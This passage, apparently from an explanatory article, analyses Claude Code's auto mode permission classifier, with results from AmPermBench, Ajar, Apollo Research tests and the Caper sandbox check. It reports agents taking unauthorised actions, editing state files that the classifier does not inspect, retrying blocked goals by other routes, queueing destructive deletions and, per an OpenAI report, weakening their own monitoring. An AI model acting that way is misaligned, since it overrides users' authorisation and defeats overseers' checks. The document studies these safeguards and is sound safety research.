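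Auto mode weakens protection for some users. Anthropic says it is a great improvement on running with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and a later version made it the built-in default on every plan. Users can still choose manual prompts, but many people keep the default setting.

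### Why a block can cost less than a prompt

A permission prompt stops the work until the user responds, even if the command is harmless. When auto mode blocks an action, it instead gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way to do the task. The agent can often continue without the user, and a false positive then usually requires one extra attempt, perhaps a few seconds of computing. A prompt that appears just after the programmer has gone home can delay the work until morning.

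In the Philadelphia warfarin trial, four patients had to wait for drugs they needed because the block offered no quick alternative. Coding agents, however, usually have several ways to reach the same result. If auto mode stops an agent from deleting a folder, for example, the agent can move the folder somewhere else.

According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This measures convenience rather than safety, but convenience matters for safety if people turned the prompts off because of the interruptions.

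Anthropic has reason to want such a low false-positive rate because false blocks add up. This holds even though, by the threshold rule, a less harmful false block should make the designer more willing to block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, in case the agent is repeatedly attempting something dangerous. With the first stage alone, false blocks would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 harmless actions on average, so a long session could have returned to the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace. With both stages, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

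A count of blocks also doesn't show how many were justified; someone would have to examine the blocked actions. About 10% of Gusto's sessions contained at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

Some of auto mode's blocks were clearly justified. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

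Letting the agent try again also gives it a chance to reach the forbidden result by another route, which is one reason for the limit on blocks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, but it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The incidents therefore aren't evidence that false positives were to blame.

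### When the user's permission is unclear

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. The researchers built a benchmark, AmPermBench, from 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could change. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other jobs have similar names. For each request, they listed which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

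They ran the requests in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and another AI model judged whether each stayed within the list. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel cluster jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
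| Restart services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| Delete stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. It blocked 19% of unauthorised actions and 20% of authorised ones, so overall its decisions were almost unrelated to whether the user had authorised an action. It did, however, distinguish between authorised and unauthorised actions when the task was to cancel jobs. When the task was to restart services, repeated attempts at the same blocked command inflated the number of false blocks.

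Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from file edits, which auto mode doesn't check. The project folders in the test contained files that recorded the state of the jobs, services and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for a task, it often edited these files directly. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unauthorised. Without the file edits, the miss rate falls to 70%.

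This gap matters most where a project's files control real systems, as server configuration files do. With ordinary code, a programmer has a good chance of spotting a bad edit and undoing it before it does damage.

The rest of the difference comes mainly from the kind of request. Anthropic's 52 examples were overreaching actions from everyday work, whereas AmPermBench puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. A user might authorise the agent to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. The agent can look up who owns each job, but the classifier doesn't receive the result, so the two commands may look equally reasonable to it.

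Anthropic's own analysis found a similar weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, the classifier may treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history. AmPermBench consists entirely of requests that test this weakness.

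The 81% miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks, because 78 of the 115 misses came from requests to delete stored files. Without those requests, the miss rate is 64%. Ji and colleagues warn that their result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's and shouldn't be applied to everyday use. Both figures can be right, because a classifier's miss rate depends on how closely the dangerous cases resemble the harmless ones.

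Auto mode made little difference on these tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) tested auto mode on tasks outside programming, such as adjusting a rent payment. Auto mode refused 1.3% to 2.5% of the actions that the task entitled the agent to take, while four other systems refused 5% to 40% of them. But auto mode also allowed about 30% of the actions that the task didn't need, compared with 8% to 13% for the others. This last measure gives more weight to serious actions, so an irreversible payment to somebody else counts 27 times as much as checking a balance.

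Auto mode therefore interrupted less than the other systems but carried a greater risk of harm. Anthropic designed it for coding, and the researchers had to instruct the agent to propose each unneeded action, so the result is weak evidence of how often an agent would take one unprompted.

### Showing the check what a command does

More information can help the classifier tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic now gives it some facts about the project, such as whether code is being copied to a public or private destination. Copying code to a company's private store is routine, but the same command can leak trade secrets if the store is public.

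Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic made changes of this kind. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so it hadn't simply trained the classifier to recognise them. But Anthropic doesn't report whether false blocks increased, so part of the gain could have come from a lower threshold for blocking.

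Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files the command changes, whether it reads passwords and whether it tries to connect to the internet. Another AI model compares this record with what the user asked for. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

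The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool with an innocent name secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool.

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's AI model, without the record of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
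| Caper's AI model, with the record of effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The record sharply reduced both the harm that Caper's model missed and the number of harmless twins it blocked. Without the record, the model could prevent most of the harm only by blocking most of the harmless twins too. When the model approved a command, running it in the isolated copy added only about half a second, so programmers would have little reason to turn the check off for being slow.

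The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' AI models, so its result reflects the design of the check rather than the version Anthropic's customers use. They also wrote the twin tasks themselves, and the tasks suit their method because the harm always shows up as a changed file. A malicious program could detect the test copy and do no harm until the real run. Caper can't undo anything that has already left the copy, such as a message to another computer. It also can't settle what a vague request meant. In a task like those in AmPermBench, it could show which job a command would cancel, but the AI model would still have to guess whether the user meant that job.
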